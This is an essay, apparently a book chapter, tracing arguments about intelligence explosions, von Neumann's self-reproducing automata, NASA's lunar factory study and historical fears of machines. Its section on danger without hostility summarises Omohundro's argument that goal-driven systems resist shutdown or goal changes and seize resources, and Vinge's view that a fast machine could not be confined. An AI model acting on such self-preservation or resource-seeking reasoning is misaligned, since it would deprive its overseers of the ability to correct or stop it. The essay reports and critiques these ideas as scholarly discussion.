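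Good's remark about teaching the machine its own construction suggests an answer. People have no plans of their own brains, but a machine's builders could give it its plans. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, developed the point in a 1966 magazine article, *Artificial Intelligence*. He expected rapid evolution to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, and he thought such a program would improve both itself and its model of itself. The machine would then understand itself better with each round of improvement, which Good had not said.

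Minsky was thinking of programs that people write. The weights of a current model reveal rather little, to an engineer or to the model itself, about why it behaves as it does, so handing over the plans is less useful.

Chalmers has a reply that avoids this difficulty. He asks whether people can extend the method that produced the first human-level machine. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible in his sense, because it produces human-level intelligence but doing it more carefully doesn't produce geniuses. Most engineering methods are extendible. If a certain amount of training on a certain number of chips yields a human-level machine, then more of both, or a better training program, will probably yield a machine above that level. On this account, neither people nor the machine need to understand intelligence. The weakness is that an extendible method can eventually stop producing improvements,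 and the argument doesn't establish how far it can be extended before that happens.

A machine might also not want to design a better one. Good knew a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this was no great obstacle, since a selfish machine could improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognisable. He may have dismissed the story too quickly. A machine that cared about some goal would want its successor, or its own later self, to care about the same goal, and it might not know how to ensure this, just as people might not know how to ensure that the machine shares their goals. This could slow an explosion down, though a machine that had no particular attachment to its goals, and whose makers simply told it to continue the work, would not have this reason to hesitate.

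### What each gain yields

The weakest point in Good's argument is the assumption that each improved system can make further improvements. Yudkowsky quotes Chalmers's version of this assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that if a system becomes more intelligent by some amount, the systems it can design become more intelligent by the same amount. Chalmers thought that denying this thesis might be the most promising way to resist the argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

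Yudkowsky concentrated on what return a system gets when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. To show why the exact return matters, he gives the example of the first nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks.

The reaction in the pile depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The growth was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from splitting atoms came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

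For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. The delay before that further improvement matters as much as k, and it is short for a better algorithm and long for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. He adds that AI is the harder case because, unlike the uranium in a reactor, it might try to undo the measures that control it.

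He then describes three positions. In what he calls the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, because for most problems known to computer science, each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. Suppose a system puts 1,000 units of effort into improving itself, and the return is the base-10 logarithm of that effort, or 3 units. If it adds those 3 units to its effort and tries again, the return rises only to about 3.0013, and it hardly grows after that. Millions of artificial John von Neumanns would then achieve only a little more than one, and would not be worth what they cost.

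In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy over many decades. Any single AI would be insignificant in an economy of more than seven billion people, so growth would accelerate gradually as AI took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. The acceleration would be gradual only in a relative sense, because Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year.

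Yudkowsky himself defends the "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1 and short delays, for two reasons. First, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not get exponentially harder for evolution to produce. Second, people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains in the way an AI could. Farming and science made people richer and better informed, but their neurons ran no faster. An AI could buy more processors or rewrite the algorithms it thinks with.

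The evolutionary reason is the weaker of the two. Yudkowsky concedes that his short statement of it is "incredibly oversimplified", and it has the same fault as Good's lizard, which is to treat evolutionary time as a measure of how hard a problem is for a designer. The point about reinvestment is much better, because that kind of reinvestment would be new. But it shows only that the effort going into improvement could grow quickly. Improvements could also get harder to find even more quickly, and measurements of research productivity are more direct evidence about that than the fossil record is.

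Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, separated the two sides neatly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes.

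Suppose a company's engineers supply 10 units of effort a month and each point of capability takes 5 units, so the system gains 2 points a month. At 100 points the system can start to help, and from then on it supplies one unit of effort a month for every 10 points of its capability. That adds 10 units to the engineers' 10, so the gain rises to 4 points a month. At 200 points the system supplies 20 of the 30 units, and the gain is 6 points a month. Most of the effort now comes from the system itself, a stage Bostrom calls the crossover.

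All this assumes that a point of capability still takes 5 units of effort. If the easy improvements have run out and a point now takes 15, the 30 units produce only 2 points a month, the same speed the company started at with a third of the effort.

Bostrom suspected that recalcitrance might be low at about the human level. For example, a system that had just learned to read properly could take in whole libraries, and its owners could move it onto many existing computers. Both could happen, but each only once. Bostrom's fraction would also fit any history of progress, because if a system improves slowly, one can always say afterwards that recalcitrance was high. It becomes a prediction only when someone measures recalcitrance independently. Still, it can help two people who argue about an explosion find out whether they disagree about the effort or about the difficulty.

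### Speed and ceilings

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, added a timetable to the argument in 1985. In his model, artificial researchers speed up the progress of the technology they run on, and growth approaches what he called an "infinity point" at a definite date.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a team of researchers needs two years of work each time it doubles the speed of computers. If the researchers are programs, they run twice as fast on the new machines, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The total time stays under four years no matter how many doublings they complete.

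No physical process can become infinitely fast, because signals take time to travel and chips get hot. Researchers who think a thousand times faster would also still have to wait a month for an experiment that needs a month in a furnace. A believer in the timetable can reply that it doesn't have to run to the end, since even five doublings would make the researchers 32 times as fast. That is reasonable, but the prediction is then less dramatic, and it depends on how much of AI research is spent waiting.

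Vinge doubted that speed was the important thing. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of it would produce any human insight. He called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He thought many speculations about superintelligence were about the weak sort.

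Vinge called the event the singularity because he thought no existing model of the future would apply after it. Von Neumann had already used the word for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, although Vinge believed he meant ordinary technical progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected the next step to be as large. Good had said he was in no position to guess what principles later machines would devise, but he predicted plenty of other things about them. Vinge took this ignorance more seriously, though it should have made him less sure that the change would come within a month or two, or even a day or two, of the first superhuman machine.

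The remaining assumption is that machine intelligence has no ceiling. In 1962 Good thought it "odds on" that there was none, but he admitted that there might be one and that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were merely very useful. In that case, he placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses.

The best argument against Good is in one of his own endnotes. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. That might explain why people are not much cleverer. Good preferred other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and a much larger head would make a person top-heavy. These limits would not apply to a machine. He also thought that machines would coordinate better than human committees, which have to communicate through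 speech, which is slow.

One of Good's co-editors added a different doubt in brackets at the end of the chapter. He suggested that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them, and gave psychical research as an example. The example is dated, but the general point still holds. A machine can be far more intelligent than a person and still make slow progress if the obstacle is something other than a lack of intelligence.

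A limit on machine intelligence would prevent an explosion only if it were close to the human level. If the most intelligent possible machine were only slightly cleverer than Newton, people would have many very good scientists and little to worry about. If it were as far above Newton as Newton was above Good's lizard, the explosion would eventually stop, but too late to make any difference to people. Nobody has produced a strong reason to expect a limit just above the human level. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best mind that physics allows met the same conditions.

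### Danger without hostility

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily be bad for people, so *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) treats the "Explosion thesis" and the "Unfriendliness thesis" as separate claims. Almost all the writers in this tradition who defended the Unfriendliness thesis did so without assuming that machines would hate anyone.

Good's proviso about docility is one example. He worried that a machine would not tell people how to control it, and a machine could withhold that for many reasons besides malice. But the proviso is circular, because people need the machine's advice when they don't know how to control it, and they can trust that advice only if the machine is already under control or happens to be well disposed. Good ran into the same problem in 1982, in another passage that lukeprog quotes. He noted that 2,500 years of philosophy had not settled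 what an ethical machine should do, and wrote that one could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems.

Vinge reports that Good also proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells everyone to treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. A superintelligent machine might follow it in case something more intelligent appeared later. Butler's machines were kind to people because they needed them, and Good's rule would give machines a reason to be kind even after that need ended. Vinge liked the idea, but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it, since it is hard to say what the machine would gain.

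Vinge thought that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that people could not confine the machine in the long run, because it could think much faster than they could.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, explains why a machine might harm people without being hostile to them. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if the system keeps running and nobody changes the goal, so it has a reason to resist being switched off or altered in that way. It also has a reason to acquire energy, materials and computing power, because they are useful for nearly everything. Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and would try to get resources without regard for anyone's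 safety, unless its designers took special precautions. An article in Scientific American makes the same point with a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it has been switched off.

Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that pursue a goal consistently and think some way ahead. A program that translates a letter and stops has no reason to defend itself. Even a system that plans ahead might have a goal so modest that seizing resources wouldn't be worth the trouble, and the coffee robot would normally do better to go to the kitchen than to disable everyone who might unplug it. Omohundro can fairly reply that people want machines that can carry out long and ambitious tasks, and will pay for them. The more ambitious the task, the more obstacles a capable system might have reason to remove, including its supervisors. The argument therefore shows that some of the features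 that make a machine worth buying also make it more dangerous, though not that every intelligent machine is dangerous.

Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are separate, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. He therefore rejects the objection, made by many people, that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would also be intelligent enough to see that it shouldn't. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would understand that people did not want to be turned into paper clips, and would use this knowledge to outmaneuver them.

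Some serious philosophers think that moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them, and they will not accept the example. It would still be unwise to rely on their view, because if it is wrong, nobody will find out until the machine exists.

A better objection is that Bostrom has shown only what is possible. Nobody is trying to build a machine that cares only about paper clips, and a developer who can choose among goals will choose something more sensible. Bostrom can accept this, because he separated intelligence from goals only to show that a machine will not acquire good goals simply by becoming more intelligent. A prediction of disaster also requires the claim that developers will try to give a machine good goals and fail, or will not try hard enough. Yudkowsky likewise holds that whether an AI with great power is a good or a bad thing depends strictly on its goals, and that even a very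 fast intelligence explosion is neither inevitably good nor inevitably bad.

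## Machines that build and repair themselves

Good's ultraintelligent machine could design a successor, but something else would have to build it. In 1970 he imagined such a machine giving its operators' jobs to robots, which leaves open who would build and repair the robots. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked on that problem in the late 1940s, asking whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself.

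Von Neumann gave his answer in talks to a few friends in June 1948 and in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He died before turning the lectures into a book. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) contains a version of them that Arthur Burks reconstructed from a poor transcript, so the wording is not always von Neumann's own.

### A threshold of complexity

Von Neumann noticed two obvious but contradictory answers to the question of whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, because it needs a full description of the product as well as rules for making it. On that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants.

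He proposed that each answer is right on one side of a threshold. A machine with too few parts can make only simpler machines, but one with enough parts can make machines at least as complicated as itself, and the process can become "explosive" if someone arranges it properly. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, but said he had no good estimate. By a complicated machine he meant one that can do difficult things. He admitted that this concept was vague, and he counted parts because he had no better measure.

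A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, formalizes the argument. It proves that in most cases offspring have less reproductive capability than their parents, and that a threshold exists.

Von Neumann's explosion is a rise in complexity from one generation of machines to the next. Each generation could take a century, whereas Good predicted a fast explosion.

### How the machine copies itself

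Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In 1948 he described eight kinds of part. Four handled signals, and the others were a girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine would identify each part it bumped into by testing it. A girder, for example, wouldn't pass on a signal.

The machine has three working units:

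- The constructor takes a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier duplicates a description symbol by symbol, whatever it describes.
- The controller starts the other two at the right moments, attaches a description to the finished machine and cuts it loose.

The description is a chain of girders that works like punched tape, with a side piece for a one and no side piece for a zero.

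The chain can also describe the constructor, the copier and the controller themselves. In that case, the copier turns it into two identical chains, and the constructor uses up one of them as it builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the other chain to the new machine and releases the machine. The offspring can do everything its parent could. The parent has no chain left, so it can't reproduce again, but Burks points out that it could if the copier made three chains.

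A common objection was that no machine could contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. In von Neumann's design, the constructor follows the chain as instructions, while the copier duplicates it symbol by symbol and needs no description of it. The chain therefore has to describe only the three units. Either step can come first. Von Neumann put copying first in the Illinois lecture and building first in a more mathematical version that he began in 1952.

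Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. The NASA study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains that a cell reads its DNA to make proteins and also copies it for its offspring.

### Inheritance without a designer

Von Neumann then added a fourth unit, which could be any other machine, such as a pump. If the description includes the pump, every offspring will have one.

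A random change to one symbol in the part of the description that covers the controller will probably make the offspring sterile. If the change is in the part about the pump, the offspring will have a different pump, and so will all its descendants, because the copier duplicates the altered description. Damage to the pump itself is not passed on, because it doesn't change the description.

This gives machines variation and inheritance, and natural selection could follow if a better pump helped a machine collect scarce parts. Von Neumann explained how machines could make others like themselves, which Alfred Marshall had only assumed about his evolving machines.

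He did not show that such machines would improve. The last of his five questions was whether they could progress to more efficient types, and he thought efficiency needed a clearer definition before anyone could answer it. According to *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, he wanted machines that would do useful work as well as reproduce, and that work could become more complex as the machines evolved.

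The proof also doesn't show where a better description would come from. Von Neumann's machine can build something more complicated than itself, but only if it is given a description of that thing, and he accepted that a description is as complicated as the machine it describes. The improvement has to come from an engineer, a lucky accident or a machine like Good's.

### Repair

Computers in the 1940s stopped at the first error so that an engineer could look for the fault, narrowing it down to one half of the machine, then half of that half, and so on. Von Neumann pointed out that this method fails when there are many faults at once. Organisms survive many errors, and he thought they probably did so by watching and reorganising themselves, with parts independent enough to take over from one another in an emergency. He added that parts that independent might also start working against each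 other.

In von Neumann's mathematical model of self-reproducing machines, the machines are patterns on an endless grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states. The grid allowed him to construct his machines rigorously, but Freitas and Gilbreath note that a machine on it cannot inspect another machine it meets, which severely limits its ability to repair others or itself.

In the 1970s Richard Laing described a machine that builds a small inspector, which moves over the machine and reports the type and position of every part. The machine can compare this report with its stored description and sometimes correct the differences. It can also reproduce from the report alone, but its offspring then inherit any damage.

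Self-reproduction and repair are closely related because a machine that can make all of its own parts can replace any of them, including the parts that do the repairs. Forster's Machine could not replace its repair parts.

### NASA's lunar factory

Freitas and Gilbreath describe an attempt to apply these ideas to engineering. In 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara, where one team worked on a factory that would reproduce itself on the Moon. The team reasoned that any lunar factory would eventually use up the local minerals, wear out or become obsolete. Sending people to rebuild it would be expensive and dangerous, so the factory should be able to build its own replacement.

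The team considered two designs. In the more detailed one, a rocket lands a "seed" of 100 metric tons, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Over the next year the seed unpacks itself into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots make the floor by melting lunar soil into slabs with focused sunlight, and a roof of solar cells provides the 1.7 megawatts the factory needs. Mining robots dig up soil, a chemical plant extracts the useful elements, and a fabrication section makes parts, which other robots assemble to expand the factory. Mobile robots carry out repairs, and a central computer runs everything.

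The team assumed at the outset that the factory would reproduce its own mass in a year. It then estimated that a seed working at that speed would need 63 to 146 tonnes of equipment and 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. Since 100 tonnes falls within that range, the team considered feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated", though it called its numbers crude. The calculation shows that the assumptions are consistent with each other, but not that the factory would work. In a paper on the same project, Freitas (1981) makes the careful claim that automata theory and existing automation made it feasible to design such a factory, though nobody has built one.

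Growth would start slowly. The study's table reaches 1,024 factories in the eleventh working year, including the year of unpacking. Each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the Moon's surface is dark half the time, so this would take 22 years. Growth would be faster if finished factories helped to build new ones. The team calculated that output could then reach about 4 billion tons a year after 18 working years, roughly the world's industrial output at the time.

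The team also warned that a compact system reproducing freely on Earth might compete with people for space and energy or smother them in its waste.

### What the factory cannot make

Self-reproduction depends on what the surroundings provide. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of robots that are complete except for a fuse. Once the first robot is working, it takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then starts working too. In a sense the first robot has reproduced, but somebody else did nearly all the work of building its neighbour.

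A self-reproducing factory's closure is the share of its parts, materials and know-how that it can supply itself. The robot with the fuse has almost no closure. The team divided closure into matter, energy and information. A factory without information closure could make all its parts and still need people on Earth to direct it by remote control.

Closure is difficult to achieve because a machine added to make a missing part may itself need parts the factory can't make. If a factory can't make ball bearings, for example, its designers can add a machine that does, but they may then need a way to make that machine's parts. The list of missing parts ends only if each one adds, on average, fewer than one new part to it. Fermi's nuclear chain reaction followed the same arithmetic, but the factory's designers want their chain to die out.

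Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, two engineers whose work the study draws on, argued that the list must end because all existing machines are made from a finite number of kinds of part, and a finite number of machines can make those parts. The list is finite, but it can still be as long as an inventory of the world economy.

The team had better evidence on raw materials. It calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every element it needed. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. A factory using the 84-element mixture of American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. In either case, between 2 and 14 kilograms would be enough for 90 per cent closure. The last few per cent require by far the most soil, so the team thought importing them from Earth might be sensible.

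These figures are for chemical elements and don't show that a factory could turn them into products that are hard to manufacture. Lunar soil is about one-fifth silicon, but the factory would still have to make that silicon into computer chips. For finished goods, the study cites earlier estimates that a factory in space could supply 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed, but those factories were not designed to reproduce. The team called the remainder "vitamin parts" because they are essential in small quantities. They might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

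### Illustration: a factory that makes 96 per cent of itself

Suppose a 100-tonne factory copies itself every year, and every copy does the same. One factory becomes two after a year, four after two years and 1,024 after ten. Suppose also that each factory makes 96 per cent of its copy's mass and imports the rest.

Each copy then needs 4 tonnes of imported parts, so the 1,023 copies need 4,092 tonnes in total. About half of that is for the last year, when 512 factories each build another.

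Whoever supplies those parts can stop the growth by withholding them. If the imports are the chips that control the machinery, 96 tonnes of girders and motors cannot make a working copy without them. The existing factories could keep running until they needed replacement chips.

A supplier can also slow the growth without meaning to. If it can deliver only 100 tonnes of parts a year, and nobody has built up a stock, the number of factories can double every year for five years, from one to 32. After that, growth becomes linear, because the supplier's capacity limits it to 25 new factories a year. The total after ten years is 157 instead of 1,024.

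The NASA team considered using this dependence deliberately. A company could sell a "mule" factory that lacked a vital process or piece of software, so it could manufacture goods but not reproduce. The team expected a black market in kits to restore the missing element, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long. A supplier would lose control once anyone else, or the factory itself, could make the missing part.

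### From the Moon to molecules

Two popular books of the 1980s drew much larger conclusions from the idea of self-reproducing industry. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler moves from replicators made of ordinary machinery to molecular ones, which would build things by placing molecules one at a time. He imagines one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of chemicals long before. Drexler warned that replicators with no more intelligence than a bacterium might spread out of control and destroy the biosphere if they could live on ordinary organic matter.

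Working with molecules would remove the need for imported ball bearings, but the first replicator would be hard to build, and nobody has done it. Drexler's qualification about the chemicals also matters because his replicators, like the lunar factories, would be limited by their supplies unless they could use whatever was around them.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would eventually know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. People would then no longer be needed, and the machines would be their heirs. He expected this within a century and was cheerful about it, as if describing children who would do better than their parents. He treated the three abilities as parts of one process of growing up, though machines could develop them at different times.

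An engineer could accept von Neumann's proof and still doubt these predictions. The proof assumes that ready-made, free parts float within the machine's reach, and von Neumann left the supply of energy for later. A real factory has to get its parts from mines, refineries and chip plants. Von Neumann himself said that by starting from finished parts he had thrown out half of the problem, and that it might be the more important half.

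The objection is right, but the proof was meant to settle whether a machine can, in principle, make something as complicated as itself, not whether anyone could build a particular factory. It shows that a machine can. Whether a real industry can do without people depends on how small and how automated a closed economy can be. Bacteria are closed in the relevant sense and very small, but they don't make computer chips. Human industry as a whole makes chips and all its own machines, but it covers much of the planet and employs billions of people. Freitas and Gilbreath concede that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown, and a later engineering paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, still calls near-total closure the most critical issue.

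## Why the fear arose when it did

People began to fear machines that would not need them more than a century before NASA's team tried to design a factory that could copy itself. The fear peaked in the 1860s and 1870s, around 1920, and in the 1950s and 1960s. Each peak followed changes in industry, science or war that writers of the time could see around them.

### Factories, Darwin and strikes

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, objected to employers who used machines to cut wages and replace skilled workers. They were not afraid that machines would rule them. Taylor and Dorin describe a second worry from the same period, that the new machines might multiply. When Disraeli wrote about machines making machines in 1844, Manchester workshops were already building machine tools that cut parts for other machines. In the same passage, his narrator asks why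 anyone should deny that a machine is alive, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. But Disraeli did not suggest how machines might escape human control.

Darwin supplied the missing mechanism in 1859. If living things could become more complex without anyone planning it, perhaps machines could too, and if people had descended from something simpler, something else might come after them. Butler read Darwin's book soon after he arrived in New Zealand. The new theory explains the timing better than the steam engines do, because the engines of 1863, when Butler wrote his letter, were not much more alarming than those of 1844. In George Eliot's book of 1879, the narrator says such ideas "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs".

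By 1920 the worry was about workers again. Henry Ford's assembly line had broken factory work into simple, repeated motions, and a revolution in Russia and strikes across Europe and America had made employers nervous. Čapek's robots, which a company sells as cheap labour, fit that moment. Their name comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and their uprising looks more like a revolution than an engineering failure.

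After 1945, it was easier to believe that an invention could end civilisation, because nuclear weapons could. In an article for Caltech (1964), the engineer Simon Ramo complained of an "enormous mismatch between technological acceleration and social lag", and cited the sudden release of huge amounts of energy as an example. Philip K. Dick set his story *Second Variety* (1953) at the end of a long war between East and West. The Western side builds killer robots that become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so it leaves them to reproduce and improve by themselves.

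### A program that beat its author

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM who worked on the problem in his spare time, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program. This was a counterexample to a claim that was easy to make about the first computers, that they could do only what their programmers knew how to do.

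The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach, assuming its opponent would always make the most damaging reply. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move.

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In rote learning, the program stored the positions it came across along with their scores, which saved time and let it look further ahead. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position, the score already took account of the three moves after that, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. After it had stored about 53,000 positions, it opened well and recognised most won or lost endings early, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel called it a better-than-average novice.

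In the other method, the program adjusted the weights by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it got later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, it gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. It practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta, and only Alpha changed its weights during a game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to move it away from weights that had stopped improving. The program played extremely badly in its first seven games, but after 28 games it was a better-than-average player.

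Samuel still did a good deal of the work. He wrote the list of 38 features and chose the fixed term that defined the task, which was to have more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away. He also improved the learning method. The first 28 games were erratic, so he made several changes, such as replacing features less often. Alpha then lost 4 games out of 28, down from 12, though Samuel warned that the two series weren't strictly comparable. In 1967 he wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it would be nice to have the computer work out better ways of searching, but that nobody had found a practical way to do so. Good's explosion requires a machine that gets better at improving itself, and Samuel's program got better only at checkers.

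### How strong it really was

Beating Samuel did not require strong play. In 1967 he described himself as "not a very good checker player". The program's fame rests mostly on one game it won in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the best players in the country. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team that built the much stronger program Chinook, describes the game in a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He writes that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and that the game was heading for a draw until Nealey made a bad mistake on his sixteenth move. The program later made a bad mistake too, but Nealey failed to take advantage of it. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master.

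Nealey won the rematch, with one win and five draws. Schaeffer writes that the program then played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship in 1966 and lost all eight. Samuel mentions only a match in 1965 against the champion, Walter Hellman, who won four games by mail and drew a hurried one in person.

The public drew a much larger conclusion from the 1962 game. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be completely solved within ten years, and by the 1970s magazines were reporting that computers were unbeatable at it. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official why his application for checkers research had failed, and the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier. Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved it in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides leads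 to a draw.

The program was still good evidence that a machine can outdo its maker. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, cited it in 1960 to warn that machines might escape their makers' control, and Samuel publicly disagreed.

### Losing jobs and being replaced

While Samuel was improving his program, Americans were arguing about automation. Unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) quotes a 1961 Time article in which a business expert called automation the nation's second most important problem, after peace. In his speech proposing to send a man to the Moon, President Kennedy also asked for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers.

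The best-known statement of the fear came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose 26 members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They sent President Johnson a memorandum about revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They argued that such machines could produce almost unlimited goods with little human help. But most people can buy goods only if they have a job. People who lose their jobs to machines buy less, so factories stand idle and more people lose their jobs.

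The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wanted the government to encourage cybernation and guarantee everyone an income. The committee warned in its covering letter that the country would otherwise face unprecedented economic and social disorder.

The memorandum was about unemployment, but parts of it read like Butler. The committee blamed unemployment on machines' abilities rising faster than many people could keep up with, which is Butler's argument from speed. It also wrote that cybernation was reorganising society "to meet its own needs", as if the machines had needs. One signatory, Theobald, claimed in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) that the latest machines could practically repair themselves. Another, Harrington, reported in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965) that ten men could make as many car engine blocks as 400 had made ten years earlier.

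The two fears had long been linked. Eliot's machines take people's jobs and later take over the planet, and Čapek's robots are made to work for people but eventually rebel. Good hoped that his machine would end the need to work, but worried that it might make people redundant. A machine that can do one person's job may cost that person a wage, and machines that could do everyone's job would not need people at all. But an unemployed person loses an income because somebody else owns the machine and keeps the proceeds. A government can fix that with taxes and payments, as the committee proposed, but payments would not help if nobody controlled the machines.

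Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". In his introduction to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), its chairman, Howard Bowen, listed the fear that machines would eventually do nearly all work alongside the fear of the bomb.

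The commission accepted that productivity had grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, up from 2 per cent earlier, and expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9 per cent a year. If working hours stayed the same, people would have to buy nearly 5 per cent more goods and services each year to keep unemployment from rising. The committee doubted that demand could grow that fast. The commission, which concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", thought it could if the government spent more or taxed less.

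By early 1966, after tax cuts, unemployment was down to about 4 per cent, so the commission seems to have been right. The test wasn't entirely clean, because the committee had argued that military spending was propping up employment, and the war in Vietnam was now adding to that spending. But the permanent mass unemployment the committee had predicted did not arrive in the following decades either. The commission assumed that people can always do something useful that machines can't do more cheaply. That was plainly true in 1966, but the employment figures don't prove that it will always be true.

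### Reason, projection, capitalism or story

A simple explanation of the fear is that people noticed a trend and followed it to its conclusion. The philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn give a modern version of Butler's argument from speed, quoted in *The last invention*, a post on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type. They compare machine ability to a steeply rising curve and human ability to a horizontal line. The history partly supports this explanation, since the fear grew when there was something new to be afraid of. Checkers shows the argument's strength and its limits. Samuel's program soon reached a plateau because he could not think of a good enough list of features, but Chinook passed the best human players in the 1990s. Bellman was right that computers would solve the game, but it took 42 years instead of ten.

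The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people are projecting their own wish to dominate onto machines. Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is a competition, so in people it comes with ambition and aggression. Engineers can build intelligence without them, and Pinker finds it telling that so many prophets of disaster imagine a machine with the psychology of an alpha male. Butler's letter fits this explanation quite well, since he was a settler in a British colony and predicted that people would become the "inferior race". But the explanation does not fit Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off only because it could not otherwise win. Nor does it fit Price and Tallinn's example of gorillas, which they say people are driving towards extinction mostly without hostility, by changing their habitat.

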